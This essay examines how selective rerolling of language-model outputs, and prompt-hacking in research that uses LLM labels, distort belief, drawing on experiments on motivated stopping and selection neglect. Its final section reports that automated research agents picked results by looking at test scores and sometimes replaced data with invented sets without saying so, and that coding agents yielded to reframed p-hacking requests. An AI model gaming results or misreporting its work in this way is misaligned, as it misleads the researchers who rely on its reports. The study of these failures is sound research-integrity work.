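| Reports every head and no tails | 1/16 | 6% |

The report is true in every row. In the last row it implies seven tails that the speaker did not mention.

Arguments work in the same way when each one makes a conclusion more likely without proving it. Suppose the historian rerolls for arguments about the harbour and gets ten, each resting on a different fact. Five favour a strike: the company had cut wages, say, and dockers at the next port had walked out. The other five favour a storm. Suppose also that each argument, taken separately, doubles the odds on its own side. All ten together give

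2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1,

so the odds should stay where they were. The historian keeps the five about a strike and shows them to a friend who had thought the two causes equally likely.

The friend looks up all five facts in the archive and finds that they are correct. Multiplying the five ratios gives 32 to 1, so the friend is now 97% sure of a strike. The friend gives each argument the right weight but wrongly assumes that the search found no others. Checking the five facts more carefully would not reveal this mistake.

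Besides the five facts, the friend relied on the absence of any argument for a storm. Readers do this all the time, because they cannot check everything and reasonably expect that a serious objection would have turned up. The absence would have been informative if the historian had worked like the curious inquirer in *The Bottom Line*, who lists all the signs on both boxes before writing down a probability. Five arguments for a strike and none for a storm would then really have favored a strike by 32 to 1. But the historian was going to discard every argument for a storm, so their absence is evidence only of which answer the historian wanted.

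A friend who knew that there were ten arguments, and that the historian had kept every one that favoured a strike, could work out that the other five favoured a storm and return to even odds. If the historian had kept only two under the same rule, the ratio would be 2² × (1/2)⁸, or 64 to 1 against a strike. A commenter on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* makes the general point that a weak case from a clever arguer is evidence against the claim.

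A proof that a sound checker accepts is different, because it holds regardless of what the curator threw away. The second defence works for arguments like Davis's correction, which one counterexample settles, but not for questions that people answer by weighing considerations, which include most of those that speculative essays discuss.

Yudkowsky warns against using this reasoning to dismiss any argument one dislikes. If the cleverest arguer says the sun is shining, it is probably still daytime. Someone annoyed by an opposing argument usually knows the best arguments for their own side already, and has no reason to think others are being withheld. The historian who suspects a storm can therefore safely read the five strike arguments, because the two historians have all ten arguments between them.

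Courts rely on something similar, since the prosecutor and the defender each have a motive to bring out what the other would omit. Yudkowsky thinks two biased advocates are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two sides. But if the harbour closed because it silted up, neither historian would reroll to get that explanation.

### How an idea comes to count as support

Curators can come to treat a paragraph they kept for its interest as evidence, usually without deciding to, partly because of how people describe model outputs. "The model said it was a strike" has the same form as "the harbour master said it was a strike". According to TsviBT, when a person asserts something, listeners assume that the person believes it for good reason, will answer questions about it, and will lose some reputation if it turns out to be wrong. None of this is true of a continuation that a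 curator kept. It would be more accurate to write "I kept a paragraph in which there was a strike", which nobody would mistake for evidence.

The risk is greater when the text imitates an expert. janus has used GPT to criticise ideas in dialogue with simulated alignment researchers, and to generate comment sections for drafts. The output can include objections that the writer had missed. But a writer who rerolled the comments until they felt right would also be choosing how favourable they were to the draft.

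janus's preface to *Language Ex Machina* attaches a clear warning, and then partly takes it back. janus asks readers to accept "on my authority" that everything in the essay is there for a reason, and describes the ideas that the curation was aiming at as "coherent, and thus inevitable". If janus means that somebody was bound to think of them sooner or later, that may well be so. As a reason to believe them it would fail, since a strike paragraph and a storm paragraph can both be perfectly coherent. janus went on to write about some of these ideas in another essay, *Simulators*, with little direct help from GPT-3. There readers have janus's own assertions to question, and can judge the arguments without trusting anyone's taste in continuations.

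Memory makes it harder to keep the label on an idea. Psychologists call working out where a memory came from source monitoring. In a 1993 review, Marcia Johnson and colleagues argued that memories do not come with a label naming their source, so people infer it from clues such as how vivid the memory is. These inferences can go wrong even when the facts were clear at the start. In a 1989 experiment by Larry Jacoby and colleagues, people read a list of unknown names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and the experimenters told them that nobody on the list was famous. A day later, the names felt familiar but the readers had lost track of why, so they were more likely to call those names famous than unknown names they had not read.

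A historian who rereads and polishes a strike paragraph all week gives themselves the same treatment. By the following month, they may remember the walkout as a fact about the harbour and forget that it came from a reroll. The experiment was about names, so it doesn't show how often this happens with model outputs, but a curator who has to remember which ideas came from rerolling is relying on a kind of memory that often fails.

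The label is lost when others quote the paragraph. Suppose the historian publishes it in a local newsletter, and two guidebooks repeat it. A visitor who reads both guidebooks appears to have two independent sources for the strike. TsviBT describes the same problem with gossip: David hears from Bob and from Carol that Alice is dishonest, without knowing that both heard it from Eve. People can sort this out if they can trace the claim to its origin and question whoever made it. Here, tracing the claim leads only to a draft that the historian liked better than four others.

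janus tells a story in *Cyborgism* that could easily pass for corroboration. It has become a running joke that when a collaborator suggests an idea, janus replies that GPT had already suggested it days, weeks or months earlier, and janus adds that "it's basically true". Two independent discoveries of one idea would be mildly encouraging. But janus had steered GPT through thousands of pages on the problems that the two of them were discussing, so the discoveries were hardly independent. If GPT had already suggested 30% of the collaborator's good ideas and 30% of the bad ones, a match would say nothing about which kind a new idea was. The joke also leaves out the misses, such as the GPT suggestions that no collaborator ever came up with. None of this shows that any of the ideas were wrong, or that janus took the matches as support for them.

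### When a search for ideas changes a belief

Curators can check whether the fourth premise is true of them. The historian writes down "60% strike" before opening the model, then writes down a new figure afterwards, before looking at any records. If the figure is still 60%, the rerolling produced only ideas, and the objection succeeds completely. If it has risen to 75% because the paragraph was convincing, the historian has used the paragraph as evidence.

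Rerolling can bias the evidence even when the historian checks every fact it turns up. A draft may remind the historian of something real, for instance that the dockers' union had registered only a month before the closure. The historian confirms the date in the register and becomes more confident of a strike. This seems a good use of rerolling, since the support came from the register and not from the model. But a historian who keeps only strike drafts will be reminded only of facts that favour a strike. After a week of checking each one honestly, they may be like the friend with five sound arguments, all on one side.

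So a search for ideas can mislead even someone who tests everything it finds, because the search determines what gets tested. The problem is worse in speculative subjects, where there is often no register to consult and the kept text remains the main reason to believe what it says. The historian can at least make as many draws looking for reasons to believe in a storm, keep the best of those too, and check them in the same archive.

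## Whether people allow for their own selecting

A historian who has kept only strike drafts can still reach the right belief by giving those drafts little weight. The fifth premise of the argument against rerolling is that curators don't do this. The second premise includes another psychological claim, that people stop looking once they find something that agrees with them. Researchers have tested both claims in the laboratory, mostly with cards, numbers and coloured balls, not with language models.

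### When people stop looking

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see if it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those who hoped for green waited much longer before accepting the result, according to a summary by the psychologist Dan Gilbert quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. They also retested themselves more.

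Ditto and Lopez also had people judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about the student, most of it damning. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept going, apparently hoping for something better.

Taking longer over bad news can be reasonable. If one person in a hundred has a deficiency and a test is right 95% of the time, someone with a bad result has only a 16% chance of having the deficiency, so they should want another test, while someone with a good result can stop. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019) raised this problem about patients who seek a second opinion in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, and designed a game that separates what people want from what is likely.

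In the game, 84 people watched televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt. They had to decide whether they were in a television factory, which sometimes made telephones, or a telephone factory, which sometimes made televisions. They could watch for as long as they liked before answering. They gained points for a right answer and lost points for a wrong one. Each person had "invested" in one kind of factory, and earned a bonus whenever they were in that kind and lost points whenever they were in the other. Their answer had no effect on the bonus, and the researchers checked that they understood this.

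People watched fewer items before deciding that they were in the factory they had invested in, and needed a smaller majority of televisions or telephones to be convinced. They mistook 31% of the bad factories for good ones, and 25% of the good factories for bad ones. A second study with 92 people gave the same pattern.

People gave the verdict "good factory" in about 75% of good factories and 31% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.4. "Bad factory" had a ratio of 2.8 in the other direction. The welcome verdict was therefore slightly weaker evidence but still informative, and Gesiarz and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two verdicts. A historian who rerolls without limit and doesn't keep count gets a ratio of 1. The ratios differ because people in the factory game could stop when they liked but could not discard a television they had already seen.

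Gesiarz and colleagues then fitted a model in which evidence moves a running total towards one of two thresholds. In the best-fitting version, the total started slightly closer to the welcome conclusion (0.512, where 0.5 is neutral) and moved faster in good factories than in bad ones. The difference in speed appeared in 87% of the participants and is harder to correct than the biased starting point, because the starting point matters less as evidence accumulates, while extra weight on welcome evidence keeps adding to the error.

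Suppose the historian's model is right 70% of the time and its drafts are independent. The historian reads ten strike paragraphs and ten storm paragraphs, which should cancel out. But if the historian counts each storm paragraph at half strength, the ten storm paragraphs cancel only five of the strike paragraphs. The historian ends up at (7/3)⁵, or 69 to 1 in favour of a strike, without discarding any drafts.

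A historian may believe there was a strike without wanting there to have been one. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* is closer to that case. It reports that people who were highly confident in a simple perceptual decision gave more weight to later evidence that agreed with it. The decision involved little emotion, so a belief may bias the search even if the believer has nothing to gain. A historian who is 95% sure of the strike may also read storm paragraphs less fairly than one who is 60% sure.

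*The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality* reports that people who tended to stop gathering information early were also more prone to see a nonexistent causal connection in a task about whether a medicine cured patients. One explanation the paper considers is that some people give too much weight to cases that fit the hypothesis, such as patients who took the medicine and recovered. That would make them both stop early and overrate the medicine, but a correlation can't establish which of these habits, if either, causes the other.

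In three studies of consumer choices, Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, found no tendency to look for information that supported the product a shopper was leaning towards, whether the products were cheap or expensive, or bought for pleasure or for use. They treat biased search after a decision as well established. A historian who is still undecided may therefore search more fairly than one who has already told the local history society that it was a strike.

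However, the shoppers' task differs from rerolling because a shopper chooses which information to look at next, while a curator can choose only whether to draw another draft, not what it will say. The saliva strips and the factory game both suggest that people are biased in choosing whether to continue. This supports the psychological half of the second premise, though the bias in the factory game was modest.

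### How stopping distorts later estimates

Choosing when to stop can distort people's judgement even when they don't care what the answer is. In *The distorting effect of deciding to stop sampling*, Coenen and Gureckis asked 276 people to turn over cards from 50 decks, each with a different mixture of red and blue. They could see up to 24 cards per deck, and every card took five cents off a possible $2 bonus. One group said which colour was more common in the deck, and the other estimated the proportions.

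People who only had to name a colour stopped early if the first few cards matched, and continued if they were mixed. That saves money, but it leaves many samples with only one colour. The estimators took more cards, and the colours they had seen had little effect on when they stopped.

The trouble comes when someone reuses the first kind of sample for a different purpose. Suppose a teacher's students each get 70% of their answers right. An inspector looks at two answers from each student, stops if both are right or both are wrong, and otherwise looks at four more. The average of the students' scores in these samples is

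0.49 × 100% + 0.09 × 0% + 0.42 × 63.3% = 75.6%.

For a teacher whose students get 30% right, the same method gives 24.4%. This widens the gap between the two teachers from 40 points to 51, even though the inspector recorded every answer honestly. The inspector can correct this just by pooling the answers, so that a student with six answers counts three times as much as a student with two.

Coenen and Gureckis tested whether people make this mistake. In their second experiment, 58 people saw test answers from 100 students, 50 for each of two teachers, and then estimated each teacher's average. Those who only had to judge whether each student was mostly right or mostly wrong collected samples with more extreme averages. But the effect on their estimates of the teachers was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), possibly because the experiment was too small. In a later preprint, *The distorting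 effects of deciding to stop sampling information* (2021), they report that people's inferences were biased in the predicted way. It is reasonable to expect some distortion, but these results don't establish how much.

Rerolling gives the historian an especially lopsided set of samples, because every search ends with a draft in which a strike closed the harbour. Suppose the real cause was a storm, so a strike is the cause in only 30% of the model's drafts, and the historian rerolls until they get one of these on each of many evenings. If they remember the share of strike drafts from each evening and average those shares, they will get about 52%. The average is too high because an evening that ended at the first draft counts as 100% and has the same weight as an evening with ten drafts. The historian will think the model produces slightly more strike drafts than storm drafts, when it produces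 more than twice as many storm drafts. If they have forgotten the rejected drafts, they will think every draft gave a strike as the cause.

### Evidence that people leave out

The psychologist Klaus Fiedler has argued that people are often fairly good at reading a sample, but go wrong because they don't ask how it arose. In one of his examples, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Someone who looks through the records of 50 women with cancer and 50 without will find about 40 positive results in the first group and five in the second. About 89% of the positive results they see therefore belong to women with cancer, compared with 8% in the whole population.

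Every record is genuine and 89% correctly describes the sample, but it is a mistake to apply that figure to the population, because half the records came from a group that makes up 1% of the population. In experiments that Fiedler and colleagues published in 2000, people drew the records themselves, yet those who sampled this way did not allow for their own selecting and gave estimates that were far too high.

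In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) studied selection that depends on what the participant already believes. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them at least three more numbers, including all the others on the side they had guessed, but left out some or all of those on the opposite side. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin.

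In one task the first number was 150, so nearly everyone guessed high. The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110, and left out two numbers. Since it would have shown any high number, both missing numbers had to be low, and a low number is 70 on average. The best estimate is therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110,

whereas the average of the four visible numbers is 130. The median answer was 120. In a comparison group, who saw the missing numbers as two 70s, the median was 110.

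Enke measures the mistake with a number χ (the Greek letter chi):

stated belief = (1 − χ) × correct belief + χ × naive belief.

Someone who fully corrects for the selection has a χ of 0, and someone who takes the visible numbers at face value has a χ of 1. An answer of 120 in the task above gives 0.5. Over eight tasks, the average χ was about 0.5 higher among the 74 people who had to deal with the selection than among the 38 people in the comparison group. Their answers were less accurate, so their expected earnings for accuracy were €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the comparison group.

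That average combines many people who corrected properly for the missing numbers with many who ignored them completely. Among those who answered consistently, 87% did exactly one or the other, and very few made a partial correction. People with better school grades neglected the missing numbers less. Six practice tasks, with the right answer shown after each, didn't help.

Enke varied the tasks to find out why people neglected the missing numbers. In one version the computer chose at random which numbers to leave out, so participants could assume that each was 100. People made the same mistake about as often, which suggests that understanding selection was not the main difficulty. In two other versions, every missing number was 70 for anyone who had guessed high. Participants might see 130 four times in the easy version, and 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the hard one. People neglected the missing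 numbers more in the hard version, even though they took longer over it and the missing numbers were no harder to work out.

Enke concludes that many people never think of the missing numbers, especially when they are busy with the visible ones. An on-screen reminder to think about the missing numbers cut this neglect by about half.

If that is right, a curator might be worse off than Enke's participants, because a page of fluent prose demands more attention than four numbers. But Enke's participants never saw the missing numbers, while the historian had the advantage of reading at least part of each rejected paragraph a minute or two before. Enke's experiment doesn't test whether those paragraphs still come to mind when the historian decides what to believe.

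### When people do correct

People can allow for selection well when they know exactly how it works and the arithmetic is easy. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) gave each participant a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability, and the rest blue. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, returning each to the urn. It showed the participant every red ball drawn but, on average, only one in ten of the blue ones. The participant then guessed how many red balls the urn held and said how confident they were.

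Three groups of 62 students played with different instructions. If they had guessed well, about a third of their guesses would have been 60 red balls.

| What participants knew | Guesses of 60 red balls |
| --- | --- |
| The exact rule for showing balls | 31.3% |
| Some draws were hidden, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% |

The group that knew the rule could easily work out the hidden draws. The computer drew five balls each round and showed every red one, so a participant who saw two red balls knew the other three were blue. The next group also knew there had been five draws, but did hardly better than people who had heard nothing about hidden draws.

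People should have suspected that the balls on the screen were unrepresentative. With 40 red balls in the urn, 50 draws give about 20 reds and 30 blues, and the computer shows only about three of the blues. That makes the visible balls 87% red, although everyone knew that no urn was more than 60% red. Yet people became more confident as the rounds went on, and those who knew only that some draws were hidden were about as confident as those who knew the rule. Training in statistics did not help. Students who scored well on a test of reflective thinking relied on the visible balls more consistently, so they were more likely to guess too high.

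Enke's participants also knew the exact rule, but many of them still ignored the missing numbers. The most likely explanation is that their task was harder. They had to work out an average with up to six numbers, while the students with the urn chose among three answers. In Enke's easy version, the median participant showed no neglect. Knowing the rule seems to help only when people think to use it and find it easy to apply.

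A note saying "chosen from several drafts" may do little good, because it gives readers about as much information as the students had when they knew only that some draws were hidden. "Fifth draft; the first four blamed a storm" would be much more useful, because readers could calculate how much to allow for the selection. It is less clear whether curators can allow for their own selecting. The historian knows how the drafts were chosen, having chosen them, but nobody can calculate with "until it felt right."

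An experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann gives some grounds for optimism. Participants seem to have allowed for the slant in a sycophantic language model's advice, though the model rather than the user had done the selecting.

### Poems that a person picked

In 2021 Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink gave GPT-2 the opening lines of poems by humans and had it continue them. They then paired the human poem with either a random continuation or the one a person had chosen as the best. Across two experiments, 830 participants could earn money by telling which poem was which. They could do this when the machine's poem was a random one, but not reliably when a person had picked it.

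Someone who saw only the picked poems would therefore have overrated GPT-2. Selection matters less for this judgement now, because ordinary outputs have improved so much. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery used the first poems that a version of ChatGPT produced, without picking among them, and their readers identified the author correctly slightly less often than chance.

Both experiments were about how readers judge a model. Neither measured whether the poems changed anyone's beliefs about the world, or what the person who picked them came to think, whereas the fifth premise is about how a curator judges a claim.

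### An experiment on rerolling itself

There is evidence that people stop sooner at welcome news, from studies using saliva strips, cards and a factory game, and that they neglect what a selection left out, from studies using medical records, numbers and coloured balls. No participant in these studies read and rejected four fluent paragraphs and then decided how far to believe a fifth, though an experiment to test this would not be hard to run.

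Researchers could collect a few dozen obscure events, each with two plausible causes and records showing which one was right, and have a model write a large stock of paragraphs for both causes. A program would then show participants paragraphs from this stock, drawing one for the true cause 70% of the time, and participants would know this rate. Using a stock instead of a live model makes the draws independent, so the researchers could calculate exactly how strongly anyone should believe each cause after any number of draws. Participants would estimate how likely each cause was before reading anything and again at the end, and would earn more for accurate estimates.

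Chance would decide which group each participant joined:

| Group | What participants read |
| --- | --- |
| One draw | The first paragraph the program serves |
| Free rerolling | As many paragraphs as they like, keeping one |
| Someone else's choice | Only the paragraph that a matched reroller kept |
| Someone else's search | All the paragraphs the matched reroller drew, in the same order |

People in the "someone else's choice" and "someone else's search" groups would each be matched with a reroller who began with a similar opinion on the same question. The "someone else's choice" group would know that a person who shared their view had kept the paragraph after an unknown number of draws, so it should hardly change their minds. If they discount the paragraph but rerollers don't, people are more alert to other people's selecting than to their own. The "someone else's search" group would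 have the same information as the rerollers and differ only in having no control. If the rerollers end up surer of their original view than this group, the choosing itself must have made the difference.

Enke's χ would measure how far a participant's answer lies from the correct belief (χ = 0) toward the naive one (χ = 1). A participant might start out 60% sure of a strike, reject four paragraphs about a storm, and keep a fifth about a strike. The correct belief, based on all five paragraphs, is then 11%, and the naive belief, based only on the fifth, is 78%. An answer of 65% gives a χ of about 0.8.

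The researchers could also see whether rerolling left people better or worse informed. A common score is the squared difference between someone's stated probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false), so a lower score is better. For participants who start out 60% sure and are right 60% of the time, the possible results are:

| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Rerolling until a draft agrees, and weighing every draft | 0.18 |
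| One draw, weighed correctly | 0.20 |
| No model at all | 0.24 |
| Rerolling until a draft agrees, and weighing only the kept one | 0.27 |

Rerolling is therefore the best of these methods if people allow for the rejected drafts and the worst if they don't. A curator who ignores those drafts would do better without the model. Going by Enke's results, the average reroller might well fall in between, with some participants near 0.18 and others near 0.27.

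The analysis would have to count everyone in their assigned group, even people in the rerolling group who kept their first draft. Analyzing only the people who rerolled many times would select those who kept getting drafts they disagreed with, and they may differ from the others in knowledge or stubbornness. If final probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 250 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. The researchers should fix the sample size in advance.

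They could test remedies at the same time by showing some of the rerollers a message before the final question. One version would say only that they had rejected four drafts, and another would add that all four gave a storm as the cause. The urn experiment suggests that the second would work better. If it did, the makers of a writing interface could easily add such a message, since the program already has the rejected drafts.

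A further study could use a live model and open questions, such as whether a particular kind of mind could be conscious. The researchers would have no documented answer and no exact belief to compare participants' beliefs with. But if people randomly assigned to reroll freely ended up surer of their prior views than people given a single output, that would still be a reason to worry about rerolling on questions where nobody can look up the answer.

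## When model outputs are the data: prompt-hacking in research

Social scientists used to pay students to read thousands of tweets or party manifestos and label each one, such as left-wing or right-wing. Many now have a language model do the labelling and then run a statistical test on the labels. A researcher who dislikes the result can reword the prompt and have everything relabelled the same afternoon. Critics have compared selective use of a model in this kind of research to p-hacking, and others have measured how often such use leads to false conclusions.

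### Prompt-hacking and PARKing

The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris introduced the term prompt-hacking in *Prompting Considered Harmful*, a 2024 opinion article in Communications of the ACM. Morris mainly argues there that typed prompts are a poor way to control a model. But she also fears that AI research is heading for a replication crisis like the one in psychology, because researchers may try dozens or hundreds of prompts and report only the one that worked. They may also fail to check whether the result holds with a slightly different prompt or on another model. Her only concern about repeated draws is that researchers may not check whether the same prompt gives the same result on the same model a second time.

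Morris thinks researchers can do all this without noticing. She wants papers to list which prompts researchers discarded and why. She also suggests "prompt pre-registration", in which researchers commit to their prompts beforehand.

Kosch and Feger extended the comparison from AI research to any study that uses a model to analyse data. They added the term PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes", modelled on HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. A researcher who PARKs changes the prompt until the result fits the hypothesis.

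They also think prompt-hacking is harder to expose than p-hacking, because rerunning a prompt, unlike rerunning a statistical test, may not give the same result. But a prompt-hacked result can also reproduce perfectly. If a researcher tried forty prompts and published the one that gave the wanted answer, a critic who runs that prompt will probably get the same answer.

Their advice on using language models for most data analysis is "just don't do it". Their article, like Morris's, is an opinion piece with no measurements.

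### Thirty-seven labelling tasks

For *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as detecting hate speech, judging politeness and sorting manifesto sentences by economic ideology. People had already labelled all the texts. The team had 18 models label them again, using five to seven reasonable prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels.

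They then tested 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might have, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. Taking the human result as correct, they counted three kinds of wrong conclusion: a significant effect where the human labels showed none, no significant effect where they showed one, and a significant effect in the opposite direction.

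The first kind can happen only when there is no effect, and the other two only when there is one. The overall risk is therefore half the sum of the three rates, which gives both situations equal weight.

| Source of the labels | False effect | Missed effect | Reversed effect | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
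| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Larger models missed and reversed fewer effects, but they produced false ones about as often as the smallest model did. Every model produced false effects in at least a quarter of cases, compared with the 5% that a significance test is supposed to allow. Random labels produced fewer false effects only because they hardly ever show a difference between any two groups.

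Even without any selection, a researcher who picks one reasonable prompt, runs it once and honestly reports the result can expect these rates.

An accurate model can still produce a false effect if its mistakes mostly go in one direction. Suppose half the sentences in each party's manifesto are right-wing, and a model labels 1,000 sentences from each. It labels every Labour sentence correctly but labels 100 left-wing Conservative sentences as right-wing. Although 95% of its labels are correct, they make the Conservative sample 60% right-wing and the Labour sample 50%, a difference far too large to be chance. In one of the real tasks, Baumann and colleagues found labels that scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy and led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

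The result from human labels is also an imperfect standard. When its p-value is close to 0.05, a second set of equally good human labels might also have changed whether the result was significant. The models' labels produced false effects most often in these cases, close to 70% of the time. Baumann and colleagues report that accounting for this uncertainty changes their estimates little. Errors also remained common when the p-value was far from 0.05.

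### Producing a chosen result

A researcher who wants a particular answer can try several combinations of model and prompt and keep the one that gives it. Baumann and colleagues tried different combinations on a set of hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination produced a significant effect. When there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

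A reviewer might object to a study that used a very small model. With only the seven best models, the figures for inventing and hiding an effect fell to 69.7% and 68.1%, so a determined researcher could still succeed more often than not. Each of those models invented effects about 27% of the time. If the 35 or more combinations had erred independently, at least one would have produced a false effect for almost every hypothesis, but for three in ten hypotheses none did. The combinations tend to err on the same hypotheses, just as repeated draws from one model share its bias, so trying more of them helps a prompt-hacker less than it would if their errors were independent.

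Baumann and colleagues also found that the style of a prompt barely predicts whether it will mislead. Including examples in the prompt or describing the task in more detail accounted for less than 1% of the variation that their analysis could explain. This means that no style is reliably safe. Researchers can still easily get a chosen result by changing the prompt, because they can see the results before deciding which prompt to use.

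### Correcting the labels

The best protection against false effects was to have people label some of the texts. Baumann and colleagues tried 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where they existed, and keeping the rest, left the rate of false effects between 30% and 38%. Analysing 100 human labels alone lowered it to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference lowered it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Researchers using this method have people label the texts that the model is most likely to have mislabelled, then use those labels to correct the final estimate.

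The corrections estimate a model's bias from a small sample, so the corrected result is less certain and real effects are easier to miss. They raised the rate of missed and reversed effects by as much as 60 percentage points compared with using the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels, ignoring the models altogether worked best on average, with an overall risk of about 20%.

None of this stops a researcher who is determined to get a particular answer. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that a correction makes the statistics valid for one analysis, but the researcher may have tried many. They have the same doubt about reporting results from several prompts to show that a finding is robust, because the researcher chooses which prompts to report.

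### Committing before the model exists

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister their models and prompts by filing a dated plan before the study begins, and then report the results from all of them. Preregistration works in a drug trial because the patients have not yet taken the drug, so nobody can know which analysis will give a good result. Thomas and colleagues argue that this protection disappears when the data come from a model that is already available. A researcher can try forty prompts, preregister the best one and then run it again.

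Their solution is to preregister the study before the model it will use is released. The researcher settles the prompts and analysis on current models, then preregisters them along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model released after preregistration.

To see how much hacking this would prevent, they chose two tasks in which any effect had to be false. One asked the model whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were publicly available. The other used food diaries from 100 people for two consecutive days, chosen without regard to what they had eaten, and asked on which day each person ate fewer calories.

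They tried 11 configurations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. One suggested that polished or generic wording might be a sign of AI, and another described the diet programme as promising. Others supplied examples, changed the sampling settings or gave the model ten items at once. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it pushed the share of false answers past a fixed threshold.

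| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True result | 0% written by AI | Second day lower for 50% of people |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |

For the reviews, one especially clear hack was changing how many the model was given at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed none of them to an AI when it got them one at a time with the plain prompt, but 13% when it got ten at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next model to appear, attributed none to an AI either way.

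The diary hacks are less impressive, because a threshold of 53% is easy to cross by luck. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Significance at the 5% level would require at least 59%, and only two of the 44 hacks reached that. After a successful hack, the same configuration crossed the threshold again on the next model 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% rate across all usable combinations of model and configuration in the diary task. This is what one would expect if many of the diary hacks had been luck.

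For the reviews, about 12% of all combinations crossed the threshold, compared with 26% after a successful hack. Some of those configurations seem to have misled successive models for the same reason. The protocol is useful because a run on a new model filters out both lucky results and slanted prompts.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice. They preregistered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, six failed on Grok 4.20. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the earlier ones.

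Waiting for a new model is not enough unless the researcher also commits to a configuration beforehand. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher free to search could have tried many more. A researcher trying to game the protocol might preregister the configuration that had the strongest effect on the current model, or the one that had worked most often so far. The protocol still stopped at least 60% of these hacks.

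Testing on the next model did not seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower for most people, the next model detected the effect about as often as a second run on the same model did. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days. Researchers could still preregister many plans privately and publish only the one that works. Registries try to prevent this by blocking near-duplicate plans or eventually making every plan public.

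### Research systems that select for themselves

In the cases described so far, a person does the selecting. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether automated research systems do the same without being told to. It examined two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which use language models to design experiments, run them and write papers about the results.

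Machine learning researchers normally develop a method on one part of their data and keep another part, the test set, for a single final check. Trying many methods on the test set and reporting the best score is a form of p-hacking, because part of the best method's lead will be luck. Both systems run several versions of a project, and a built-in judge with access to the test scores picks the most promising one.

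Luo and colleagues gave each judge five versions of a project, ranked from best to worst on every score. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best development scores had the worst test score, and asked the judges again.

| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
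| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best in development | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in development | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The developers had let the judge see the test scores, and a judge selecting the most promising version will use them, even though nobody had told either system to favour flattering results. The mistake is to report the winning score as if it came from a single final check.

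Neither system used the test data to train its methods in these experiments. When Luo and colleagues offered two equally good measures of success and arranged for one to look worse, neither system consistently reported the one that looked better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which measure the instructions listed first. It also tended to pick the first four datasets on a list of twenty, whether they were easy or hard. The AI Scientist v2 tended to pick easy datasets, but only when the instructions gave the best previous score on each. Both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented set without mentioning it in the paper.

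A finished paper seldom reveals this kind of selection. Luo and colleagues had another model look for it, and with the paper alone the model was right 53.5% of the time, little better than guessing. With the code and the log of every run, it was right 70% of the time. The log shows which runs were left out of the paper, much as the rejected branches in Loom show what was left out of a curated text.

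More recent agents refuse to p-hack when asked openly. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?*, ran 640 sessions in which two coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, analysed data from four published studies that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct. They were more willing to search for a large effect when the researchers presented the search as a way to report uncertainty.

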